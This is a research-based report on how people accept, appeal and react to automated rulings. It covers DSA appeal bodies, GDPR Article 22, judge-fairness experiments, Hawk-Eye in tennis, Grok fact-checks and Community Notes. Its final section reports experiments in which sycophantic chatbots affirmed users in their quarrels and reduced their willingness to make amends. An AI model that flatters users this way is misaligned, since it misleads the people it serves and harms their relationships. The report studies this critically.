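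Appeals Centre Europe could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply it, so the user won by default without anyone checking whether the platform was right. Counting those defaults would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but the default rate reflects the platforms' cooperation more than their accuracy. Defaults matter most for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned only 35% of those.

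Winning may also change nothing, because the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding and platforms only have to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms ended up handling content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in arguing that platforms should comply, but that doesn't easily explain the contrast between two companies facing the same body.

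A penalty for withholding evidence works only if the losing side has to accept the result. In a money dispute, an operator could hold the disputed sum until the appeal ends and then release it to the winner. If a user wins an appeal against a suspension by default, the user could automatically regain access until the platform supplies the evidence. That would occasionally let a fraudster back in, so the platform would need a quick way to keep dangerous accounts suspended.

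### The legal right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with that person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

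Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, even with a machine's advice. But adding a person at the end doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If an arbitrator signs AI drafts without reading them, the losing party might therefore have a right to contest the draft, provided that the ruling concerns that person's data. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a building company couldn't use it.

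Article 22 also leaves most of the design questions open. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or to look at new evidence, and it doesn't specify when the reviewer should change the result. An employee who looks at the same screen for two minutes and confirms the answer has arguably intervened. Someone designing an appeal should treat Article 22 as the minimum and write the missing rules before the first dispute.

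### How many errors do appeals correct?

Suppose an automated judge makes 10,000 rulings and gets 3% wrong. The losers appeal 40% of the wrong rulings and 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer decides 90% of appeals correctly, whether the original ruling was right or wrong.

| | Wrong rulings | Correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 120 | 194 | 314 |
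| Reversals | 108 | 19 | 127 |
| Errors after appeals | 192 | 19 | 211 |

Appeals correct 108 errors and introduce about 19 new ones, so the total falls from 300 to about 211. Most of the remaining errors (180) persist because the wronged party never appealed, and another 12 because the reviewer wrongly upheld the ruling.

The reviewer reversed 127 of the 314 appealed rulings, or 41%, although the machine was wrong only 3% of the time. As with challenges in baseball, the reversal rate depends on who objects, so very different machines can have the same rate.

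| Machine's error rate | Wronged parties who appeal | Correct rulings that losers appeal | Appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.65% | 104 | 41% |
| 3% | 40% | 2% | 314 | 41% |
| 10% | 40% | 7.2% | 1,048 | 41% |

The 59% overturn rate for social media likewise doesn't show how often platforms are wrong about the posts of people who never appealed.

In the same example, a perfect reviewer would leave 180 errors, only 31 fewer than before. If 80% of wronged parties appealed to the original, imperfect reviewer, about 103 errors would remain. An operator may therefore do more good by explaining clearly in the ruling notice how to object than by appointing a better appeal panel.

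Encouraging everyone to appeal is less helpful. If losers appealed 10% of the correct rulings instead of 2%, the reviewer would wrongly reverse 97 of them, leaving 289 errors in total. If they appealed more than about 11% of the correct rulings, appeals would create more errors than they corrected. The 90% accuracy assumed for the reviewer is too high if it tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. If it caught only half of the machine's errors that were appealed, but was right about 90% of the correct rulings, appeals would leave about 259 errors even at the 2% rate.

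To estimate the machine's real error rate, the operator has to check rulings that nobody appealed. In the example, 1.9% of those are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 errors. Because the same reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, it would flag about 115 of the 1,000 rulings, and only about 17 of those would be real mistakes. The operator would do better to have several people decide each sampled case independently, and to look closely at the cases where most of them disagree with the machine.

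## What makes people accept or reject a machine's ruling

A loser who doesn't appeal a machine's ruling hasn't necessarily accepted it. He may not know how to object, or may think it isn't worth the trouble. Researchers usually study acceptance more directly, by asking people how fair a decision seems. In their experiments, the answers depend heavily on who won and whether a human took part in the decision, but seem to depend much less on how carefully that human checked the machine's work.

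### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) recounts two findings from the 2010s that still shape the subject. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, in which people drop an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People estimating numbers relied more on the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Both findings predate today's chatbots and concern forecasts and advice rather than rulings, so they are better treated as history than as a guide to how a losing party will react now.

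Later researchers found that people's reactions depend on whether the task seems objective or subjective and whether the decision goes their way. Experts also tend to be more averse to algorithms than non-experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). This is relevant to sport because professional tennis players are experts at judging where balls land.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment; otherwise they preferred a person. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of diagnosing skin cancer, where people resist AI even though it performs well, because they want someone to consider their own case.

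A line call meets both conditions, but a builder's excuse for finishing late probably doesn't, at least to the builder. A recruiter may think of sorting CVs as routine while an applicant finds it very personal, so an operator's own sense of which disputes are routine is a poor guide to how the parties will feel. The theory may also be a little circular, since the people who rated each task for the analysis might have called a task personal partly because a machine seemed out of place there.

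Aversion also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average effect against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a higher rating than one judging an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and weaker in more realistic studies. But the participants were consumers, most of whom hadn't just lost a dispute, and reactions were more negative in areas such as public safety.

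### Human judges and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans each read a short invented story about a man called John Smith who went before a court. Smith lost in every version: he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning step by step. In a hearing before the algorithm, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed what he said.

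Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm didn't differ significantly among the three stories, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a somewhat larger gap for sentencing than for refunds.

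If their effects add up, a hearing and clear reasoning together raise an AI judge's perceived fairness by about 0.60 points, which is more than the gap between AI and human judges. An AI judge that offers both should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither, and Innovation Origins reports this result. But both also made human judges seem fairer, so a court that already provides them can't close the gap by having an AI judge provide them too. The finding is more useful where the existing human process is poor, for example where an official decides small claims from a file and sends out a form letter.

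Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether Smith had a voice or the judge understood him. This finding is tentative because participants rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have marked down the accuracy of a process they had just called unfair. The stories had also told participants that both the human and the algorithm were highly accurate, which evidently wasn't enough to close the gap. Publishing a machine's real error rate might be more convincing.

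### How much human review people want

People mind a machine's involvement much less if a human judge has the last word. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, July 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Hermstrüwer (2026) explained in a talk on the work that the human judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others. Participants again considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, and a brief review worked as well as a thorough one.

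In a smaller experiment with similar results, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants thought the AI's decisions were less fair and the joint ones about as fair as the human's. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations between joint and human decisions. The larger study is much better evidence that people see those two as similarly fair.

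Chen and colleagues warn that their result creates an incentive for "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Suppose an algorithm gets 10 bail decisions in 100 wrong. Judges who study each file correct five of them, and judges who glance at the recommendation correct none. If the public thinks both arrangements are equally fair, the court gains no approval by paying for the slower one, but choosing the faster one leaves five more decisions wrong. The same incentive exists in arbitration, where the parties see the arbitrator's signature but not how much time went into the review. Planting errors in drafts and checking whether reviewers catch them can show that review works, which public approval can't.

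People may object to a rubber stamp if someone describes it as one. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, gave 1,800 Americans a story about a judge deciding on bail or a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, combined it with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. These are the average ratings on five-point scales:

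| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | Full reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |

In this study, a human judge was present in every version of the story, yet ratings fell as the judge relied more on AI. This seems at odds with the 2026 result. The wording may explain the mismatch, since a judge who "fully relies" on a tool has openly given up the decision, while one who briefly reviews a recommendation still seems to be making the decision. The differences in ratings were also small, perhaps because most of the questions on each scale were about judges in general rather than the one in the story.

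### Who is reassured by a human judge

In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. A plausible explanation, which the abstract doesn't establish, is that a judge's involvement is less reassuring to people who expect judges to treat them unfairly. Langenbach (2025) presented an earlier version of the work, with about 4,800 observations, in which the fairness gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

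Fine and colleagues' figures give little support to their summary's claim that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. Black participants rated procedural justice slightly higher on average (3.39, against 3.32 and 3.30), but those averages include ratings of judges who used no AI. The effect of AI use on the ratings didn't differ significantly by race, although there was a more complicated pattern involving race, AI use and the type of case. Participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants than White ones. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a judge's endorsement would make people trust AI more.

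A court that wants to know whether its own users accept a system should report results for each group it serves, because average acceptance could be high even if the people who trust the court least remained unconvinced.

### Winning makes the process seem fairer

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, asked 929 people in Germany for their preferences about tasks at work, working hours, an allotment garden and a kindergarten place. The participants believed that an AI was dividing these among a group of people, but there was no AI. The researchers randomly gave each person their preferred option in half of the scenarios.

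Getting the outcome they wanted was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the system was fair, trusted it, accepted its decision and would use it again. Winners even rated the procedure higher, although it was the same for everyone. People also gave better ratings when they saw the task as mechanical.

Explaining the system made no overall difference. Some participants got no explanation, some got a short list of the factors considered, and some got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The explanations came before the result, and none told individual participants why they had lost. This may explain the apparent conflict with the 4,250-person experiment, in which specific reasons made automated decisions seem fairer.

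Satisfaction surveys can be very misleading because people rate a process higher when they win. Suppose winners rate any process 5.5 out of 7 and losers rate it 3.5. A system that upholds 70% of claims will average 4.9 among claimants, and one that upholds 40% will average 4.3. That difference of 0.6 is larger than the gap between human and AI judges in the John Smith experiment, but it doesn't show which system is fairer. An operator could raise its score just by granting more claims, at the expense of whoever has to pay them.

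The experiment had no human decision-maker for comparison, and nobody actually lost a kindergarten place. It shows that people confuse a good result with a good process, but not whether they do so more with machines than with judges.

### Helping losers accept a result

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a way to encourage it among 181 online workers. The topics were the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers over foreign ones.

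The researchers varied whether participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, and whether they used an interactive map that placed people according to their predicted support for each proposal. Clicking on a person showed their background, recordings of their voice and the experiences behind their view. The map directed users to three people with different positions before letting them explore. All participants then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences.

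People who had used the map found the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood others better. The map didn't consistently make them more curious about the other side or more willing to talk to it, and for some it seems to have made the divisions more obvious.

The AI in this experiment collected and displayed opinions, and the decision was presented as a majority vote, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about machine rulings. Still, a similar approach might help in a two-sided dispute. A builder who loses a claim might accept the ruling more readily after reading what six weeks without a kitchen had been like for the client. The risk, as with token review, is that a moving account from the winner could make a wrong ruling easier to accept. The operator should show such an account only alongside the evidence and reasons the builder needs to check the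 result.

### When people's own money is at stake

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) had people play a game for real money, whereas vignettes ask people to imagine how a ruling would feel. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point contributed produced half a point for each player, so contributing raised the group's total but left the contributor with less. Anyone who put in less than the full 200 received a penalty, and could choose whether it came from a computer or from a fifth participant acting as judge.

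In one version, a table fixed the penalty. A player who contributed 100 points lost 95, worth about €3.50 if that round was chosen for payment. In another, the penalty for the same offence could be either 95 or 150 points. The human judge chose between them, and the computer picked one at random. In the third, players didn't know the size of the penalty in advance.

Serious offenders preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the punishment would be. Players mostly rated the human and the computer as similarly fair, but they thought the lighter of the two penalties was fairer when a person had chosen it. That penalty took the same number of points whoever chose it, so players were apparently giving the human judge credit for mercy. They reasonably gave the computer no such credit, because it chose the penalty at random.

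These players' ratings don't establish that the fairness gap disappears once people have something to lose, because the players had picked their own judge and people who dislike computers presumably never rated one. The offence was also a matter of record, with no conflicting accounts to weigh, and people tend to accept machines for such tasks anyway. The court vignettes avoid the self-selection problem because the researchers assigned the judge at random. Together, the two methods suggest that people will often choose a machine for a clear-cut question when they fear what a human might do, but that they still value a human's freedom to go easy on them.

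There is much less evidence from people subject to real rulings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys.

### Tennis players and baseball players

Professional athletes have far more at stake, and their reactions differed between two sports. At Wimbledon in 2025, Jack Draper and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova complained about the new line-calling system. Baseball's challenge system got a warmer reception in 2026, and players kept asking for the machine's ruling even though they lost nearly half of their challenges.

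This comparison is rough. The tennis evidence is mostly what a few players said after bad experiences. Players use challenges because they hope to gain from them, so their use doesn't show that players think the system is fair. Nobody seems to have asked players in both sports the same questions.

Seeing a machine fail may make people less willing to accept its rulings, as in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, but it can't fully explain why tennis and baseball players reacted differently. Wimbledon's failure was conspicuous, but baseball players also kept challenging after their system apparently got Tyler Soderstrom's challenge wrong. Expertise can't explain the difference either, since players in both sports are experts.

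How each sport uses the machine probably matters more. A baseball player decides when to call on it, and it can correct an umpire's mistake in his favor. A tennis player under live line calling never asks for a ruling and mostly notices the machine when it goes against him. Live calling also took away the challenges to line judges that tennis players had been allowed since 2006, while baseball's system gave players a new power. In a 2018 follow-up study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, which supports the idea that control helps.

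The best evidence comes from baseball's minor-league poll, in which far more players and staff preferred a challenge system than wanted the machine to call every pitch. The sport and the technology were the same, so neither can explain the difference. On this evidence, baseball players would not much like tennis's arrangement, in which the machine makes every line call. A company that plans to let a model decide every claim alone shouldn't cite baseball's experience as evidence that people will accept it.

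Consent may have helped too. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people want to know what gives a system the right to decide, however well it performs. He recommends that bodies people already recognise set the rules, that reasons come in a familiar form, and that people can get a credible second look. His main example is social media, which gave far more people a way to publish but still faced a crisis of legitimacy. The example is imperfect, because many critics also thought the platforms were performing badly. Baseball fits his first recommendation, since players sat on the committee that approved the system, and his second, since everyone in the stadium sees a picture of the pitch.

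Baseball players can't appeal the machine's ruling, but that ruling is already a second look at the umpire's call. In tennis with live machine calls, there is no earlier human call to review, and a player who doubts the machine can't appeal. The umpire's presence may also reassure baseball players, much as a human judge reassured participants in the court experiments, even though the umpire can't change the machine's ruling.

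### What to measure

An operator should record both what people say about a ruling and what they do after it, and should always keep the records of winners and losers separate.

Compliance is the share of losers who do what the ruling requires, such as paying in full by the deadline, without being forced. It means little in sport, where the score changes whatever the player thinks. Elsewhere, people may comply out of fear or resignation. They may also expect a punishment to deter offenders without thinking it fair. In *Perceptions of Justice* (2025), people expected punishments from an AI to deter more effectively than the same punishments from a human judge, though the difference was clear for only one of the two offences tested.

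Appeals are also an ambiguous measure of acceptance. A loser may decide not to appeal because he thinks the ruling was right or because he sees no point in appealing, so the operator should ask a sample of these losers for their reasons. Winners who got less than they asked for may also appeal, and the operator should count them separately.

Willingness to return is probably the most informative, provided that people have a real alternative. When a party has another dispute, does it choose the machine again? If the human option costs five times as much, the answer mostly measures price. These invented figures show why the operator should not combine the two sides:

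| Would use the same process again | Human ruling | Machine ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 80% | 87% |
| Losers | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone, if half won | 62.5% | 61% |

The overall figures are nearly the same, but losers are much less willing to go back to the machine. To compare the two fairly, the operator should randomly assign cases whose parties would accept either, because people who choose a machine probably already like machines. The operator would need about 370 losers in each group for a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

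The operator can also ask both sides to rate the process just before they learn the result and again afterwards. The change in ratings shows how much winning or losing affects their opinion.

A study of acceptance should have independent reviewers check the machine's rulings, then compare the people who rightly lost with those who should have won. If both groups comply, complain and use the system again at the same rates, their acceptance doesn't show whether the rulings are right.

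## Watching what automated rulings do to officials, players and public argument

People can accept a machine's rulings and still behave differently because of them. The best evidence comes from tennis umpires, whose calls changed once players could challenge them using Hawk-Eye. Researchers know less about how AI verdicts affect public argument, though they have run useful experiments on private quarrels. They have done little to test some of the most serious worries, such as one company controlling a judge that millions of people use.

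### Umpires changed which mistakes they made

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, circulated earlier as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, compares tennis umpires' calls with and without Hawk-Eye challenges. It covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 of them without challenges. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could count mistakes under both arrangements, including those nobody challenged.

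With challenges in place, umpires called "in" more often on close balls. They had wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and this rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points on balls up to 20 mm inside the line and by 7.7 points on balls 20 to 40 mm inside. The 4.1-point drop could be chance by itself, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

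The most likely reason is that reversing a wrong "in" call usually ends the point, while reversing a wrong "out" call means the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Umpires can avoid this by calling close balls in. A leading official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do so.

After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned a call, umpires were also less likely to make the same kind of mistake on close calls later in the match. The change was larger after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call.

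Part of the shift may have offset an earlier bias toward calling close balls out. Umpires called "in" on only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line on either side when players could not challenge, compared with 49.0% when they could. If close balls were equally likely to land in or out, the correct figure would be about 50%.

This table gives the mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between the matches.

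| | No challenges | With challenges, umpires' first calls | With challenges, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrong "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Hawk-Eye's corrections account for about 3.4 of the 4.9 mistakes that disappeared, and the change in umpires' first calls for the other 1.4. Adjusted for the type of match and shot, first calls improved by 1.1 points, which is small enough to be chance. So having a machine to catch their mistakes didn't make umpires noticeably careless, but it may not have made them more accurate either. Their first calls did get worse, by 7.3 points, on serves within 20 mm of the line.

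The tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. Among events that appeared under both arrangements, the shift towards "in" was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Baseball offers some support, since its umpires' strike zone also shrank after challenges began in 2026.

Anyone planning a review system should therefore expect officials' mistakes to change. A buyer who assumed that umpires would keep making the same mistakes would have predicted 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100 close balls, but the actual figure was 9.0. The change in officials' behavior can also reduce a system's value. By the researchers' calculation, it does so if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call. That is hard to imagine in tennis, but a court might well consider a wrongful conviction many times worse than a wrongful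 acquittal. The court would need to know whether its judges had shifted toward convicting or acquitting, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show.

### Fewer line judges, and perhaps fewer future umpires

Line judges kept their jobs under the challenge system, but most lost them when machines began making the calls live. Wimbledon cut its pool of about 300 line judges to 80 "match assistants", who support the umpires and step in if the cameras fail, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wimbledon's human touch yields to electronic eyes* (2025). The Association of British Tennis Officials said that the new role had made up for only part of the lost work, but that line judges could still find jobs elsewhere, including on the ITF World Tennis Tour, a lower professional level. Some of those jobs are also disappearing, because the United States Tennis Association's switch to machine calls covers its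 hard-court events on that tour for the next five years, according to the supplier, PlayReplay (2026).

The longer-term worry is a shortage of chair umpires, who have usually started as line judges. Sultan Gangji, who had umpired Wimbledon finals, told Tennis365 in about 2021 that chair umpires were all in their late 40s or early 50s and that the sport wouldn't notice the shortage of successors for ten years (*Ex-Wimbledon umpire believes the end of line judges will create a problem*). Pauline Eyre, who called lines at 16 Wimbledons, told CNN's Ramsay she doubted that teenagers would give up their weekends to umpire children's matches without the hope of reaching Wimbledon (*For the first time in 148 years, Wimbledon has no line judges*). Andrew Jarrett, the tournament's former referee, thinks the switch to machines was almost certainly right but accepts that it gives young officials less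 to aim for.

These are plausible predictions from people who know the work, but nobody has yet shown that recruitment has fallen. Match assistants still train as line judges, so the route exists, although it now leads to far fewer places at Wimbledon. The number of new trainees each year and the ages of working chair umpires would be better evidence. If Gangji is right, the shortage should become obvious around 2031.

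The French Open is the exception among the Grand Slams. The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026) quotes Gilles Moretton, president of the French Tennis Federation, as saying that the federation is right to keep its line judges. However, Hindustan Times reported that the tournament's director has committed to keeping them only for 2026 and said she remained open to new technology for 2027.

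### What players miss, and how they adapt

After losing a Wimbledon quarter-final in 2025, Karen Khachanov said he preferred line judges because the court felt too big and he felt too alone without them, according to RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025). Frances Tiafoe said he had enjoyed the fanfare of challenging a line judge. Barbora Krejčíková liked the old style. Aryna Sabalenka was torn but leaned towards the automated system because she no longer had to decide whether to challenge.

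Eyre thinks tennis has also lost a test of character, since players used to have to recover from calls they hated. Players still get angry, but they can do less about it. EssentiallySports' *US Open Introduces Crucial Change as Electronic Line-Calling Faces Scrutiny* recounts that at one clay-court tournament, Alexander Zverev was so sure of a mistake that he photographed the ball mark with his phone. A few remarks can't show what most players think, and Cyprus Mail described the system as largely popular with them.

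In an article posted by Armstrong (2025), the management professor Feng Li suggests that the theatre of line judging helped make Wimbledon enjoyable and legitimate. He is probably right about the enjoyment, but the claim about legitimacy is more doubtful, because players still treat results at the Australian and US Opens as valid even though both tournaments dropped their line judges before Wimbledon did.

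Being able to request a review can also change how people play. At Indian Wells in 2026, Jack Draper raised his hands during a rally against Daniil Medvedev because he thought a ball had gone long. Medvedev returned it and the rally continued. After Draper won the point, Medvedev asked for a video review, claiming the gesture had distracted him, and was awarded the point. Medvedev probably wouldn't have complained if he had won the rally.

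A player in that position gets two chances to win one point. Under Wimbledon's 2026 rules, players can still request a review for distraction after a point ends, although for several other calls they must stop playing at once. Requiring an immediate stop would remove the second chance, but it would also force a player who really was distracted to give up a rally he might have won. The same problem can arise in business, where a company might notice a fault in a hearing, say nothing, and object only after it has lost.

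### Who asks Grok, and who sees the answer

When someone asks Grok about a post on X, the exchange is public, but hardly anyone sees it. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had been displayed 44 times and had no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of requests were made in replies within existing conversations, where casual readers are unlikely to look. A typical Grok verdict is therefore closer to private advice than to a public correction, although the median doesn't capture the few replies that may have reached large audiences.

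Of the people in the study who asked Grok something, 76.8% did so only once in nearly three months. Uses in arguments, such as supporting the user's view or asking who was right, made up 18.6% of requests from people who came back, compared with 10.3% from people who asked once. The study began the day X introduced the feature, so habits may have changed since.

Wack and Warren studied a later period, January and February 2026. They collected 47,899 posts asking Grok whether something was true or correct, or telling it to check a fact. After removing deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these and judged 51.4% of them true.

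That figure depends on Grok's own judgement, so it doesn't measure how many posts were true. The researchers had a Perplexity model check 600 of the requests. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistakes, but it still seems likely that people often doubt accurate posts.

Grok's answers gave readers little help in checking them. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. If people get used to ending arguments with verdicts like these, they may not learn how to find out for themselves.

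### Why Community Notes can't say that a post is true

Community Notes, X's other way of checking posts, relies on volunteers. A contributor writes a note and marks the post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors then rate how helpful the note is. X doesn't simply count the votes, because a large political camp could then get any note it liked displayed. Its program tries to predict each rating with a formula:

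predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems after allowing for the other terms. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the program works out from past ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the *f* terms account for its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note generally needs a high *i*ₙ to appear under the post, which means it has to be rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

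A note that labels a post "not misleading" can't appear on X, however good its ratings are. Notes need "Helpful" status to be displayed, and Wack and Warren found that X's public code filters these notes out before awarding that status. X paused ratings-based statuses for such notes in March 2022 because raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later restored some statuses and says it plans to restore "Helpful" too.

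X's reason was sensible for posts that nobody doubts, but every post in this study had at least one person asking whether it was true. X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote supporting 1,557 of the posts. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note, and 84.4% had received no note of any kind. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which usually answered within a minute. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that asking Grok about a post more often made a displayed note more likely, so the two systems seem to work separately.

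Grok's confirmation of true posts may be its most useful contribution. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. A system that displays only warnings can't help someone who wrongly doubts an accurate post. Warnings on some false headlines can also make unmarked false headlines look more accurate.

### Do AI verdicts change minds?

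Neither study of Grok measured whether people accepted its answers, so the evidence on acceptance comes from experiments. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Later work cited by Bobek and colleagues found that such conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human. But the AI answered each person's own arguments over several rounds, which is quite different from posting two sentences under a stranger's claim.

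Shorter verdicts can also persuade people, even when the verdicts are wrong. In another 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's judgements of political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but people got no better overall at telling true from false. They became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones that it was unsure about. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but readers might also trust them more.

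People seem less willing to accept a verdict from a judge they associate with the other side. In the experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved participants' beliefs on average. But when participants knew that Grok had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. If they are choosing the bot they expect to agree with them, its verdict is unlikely to settle their arguments with other people.

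Some people who tag Grok aren't asking for a ruling. When Wack and Warren checked their sample with a model, it classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question. Other researchers found smaller shares of joking requests, so this estimate may be high. Still, someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent has little reason to accept an unfavourable answer.

To find out whether users defer to Grok, researchers would need to record users' beliefs before and after they ask it for a verdict, and separate the verdicts that supported the user's side from those that went against it. Researchers could also count how often users respond to a verdict against them by rewording the question or trying another bot.

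### How chatbots affect private quarrels

A chatbot that tells people they are right can make them less willing to repair a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a quarrel, then read a reply that either supported or blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a past quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

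Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who got the supportive version.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
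| Imagined quarrel, reply said to be from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, presumably because they had more information than the chatbot. Friendly wording made no clear difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so an "AI-generated" label probably wouldn't help much.

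An important limitation of the live experiment is that no group used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot at all. Cheng and colleagues explained in their October 2025 preprint that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The difference of 0.49 is therefore between people whom a chatbot supported and people whom it blamed, and some of it may come from the blame. Nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some people in the blamed group may have become too willing to apologise. The experiment also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised.

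The study's test of the chatbots themselves needs similar care. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and cleared the writer 51% of the time on average. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so guessing at random would have cleared about half. Retelling each quarrel from the other person's side, as some of the same researchers did in *ELEPHANT*, is a much better test of whether a model favours its user.

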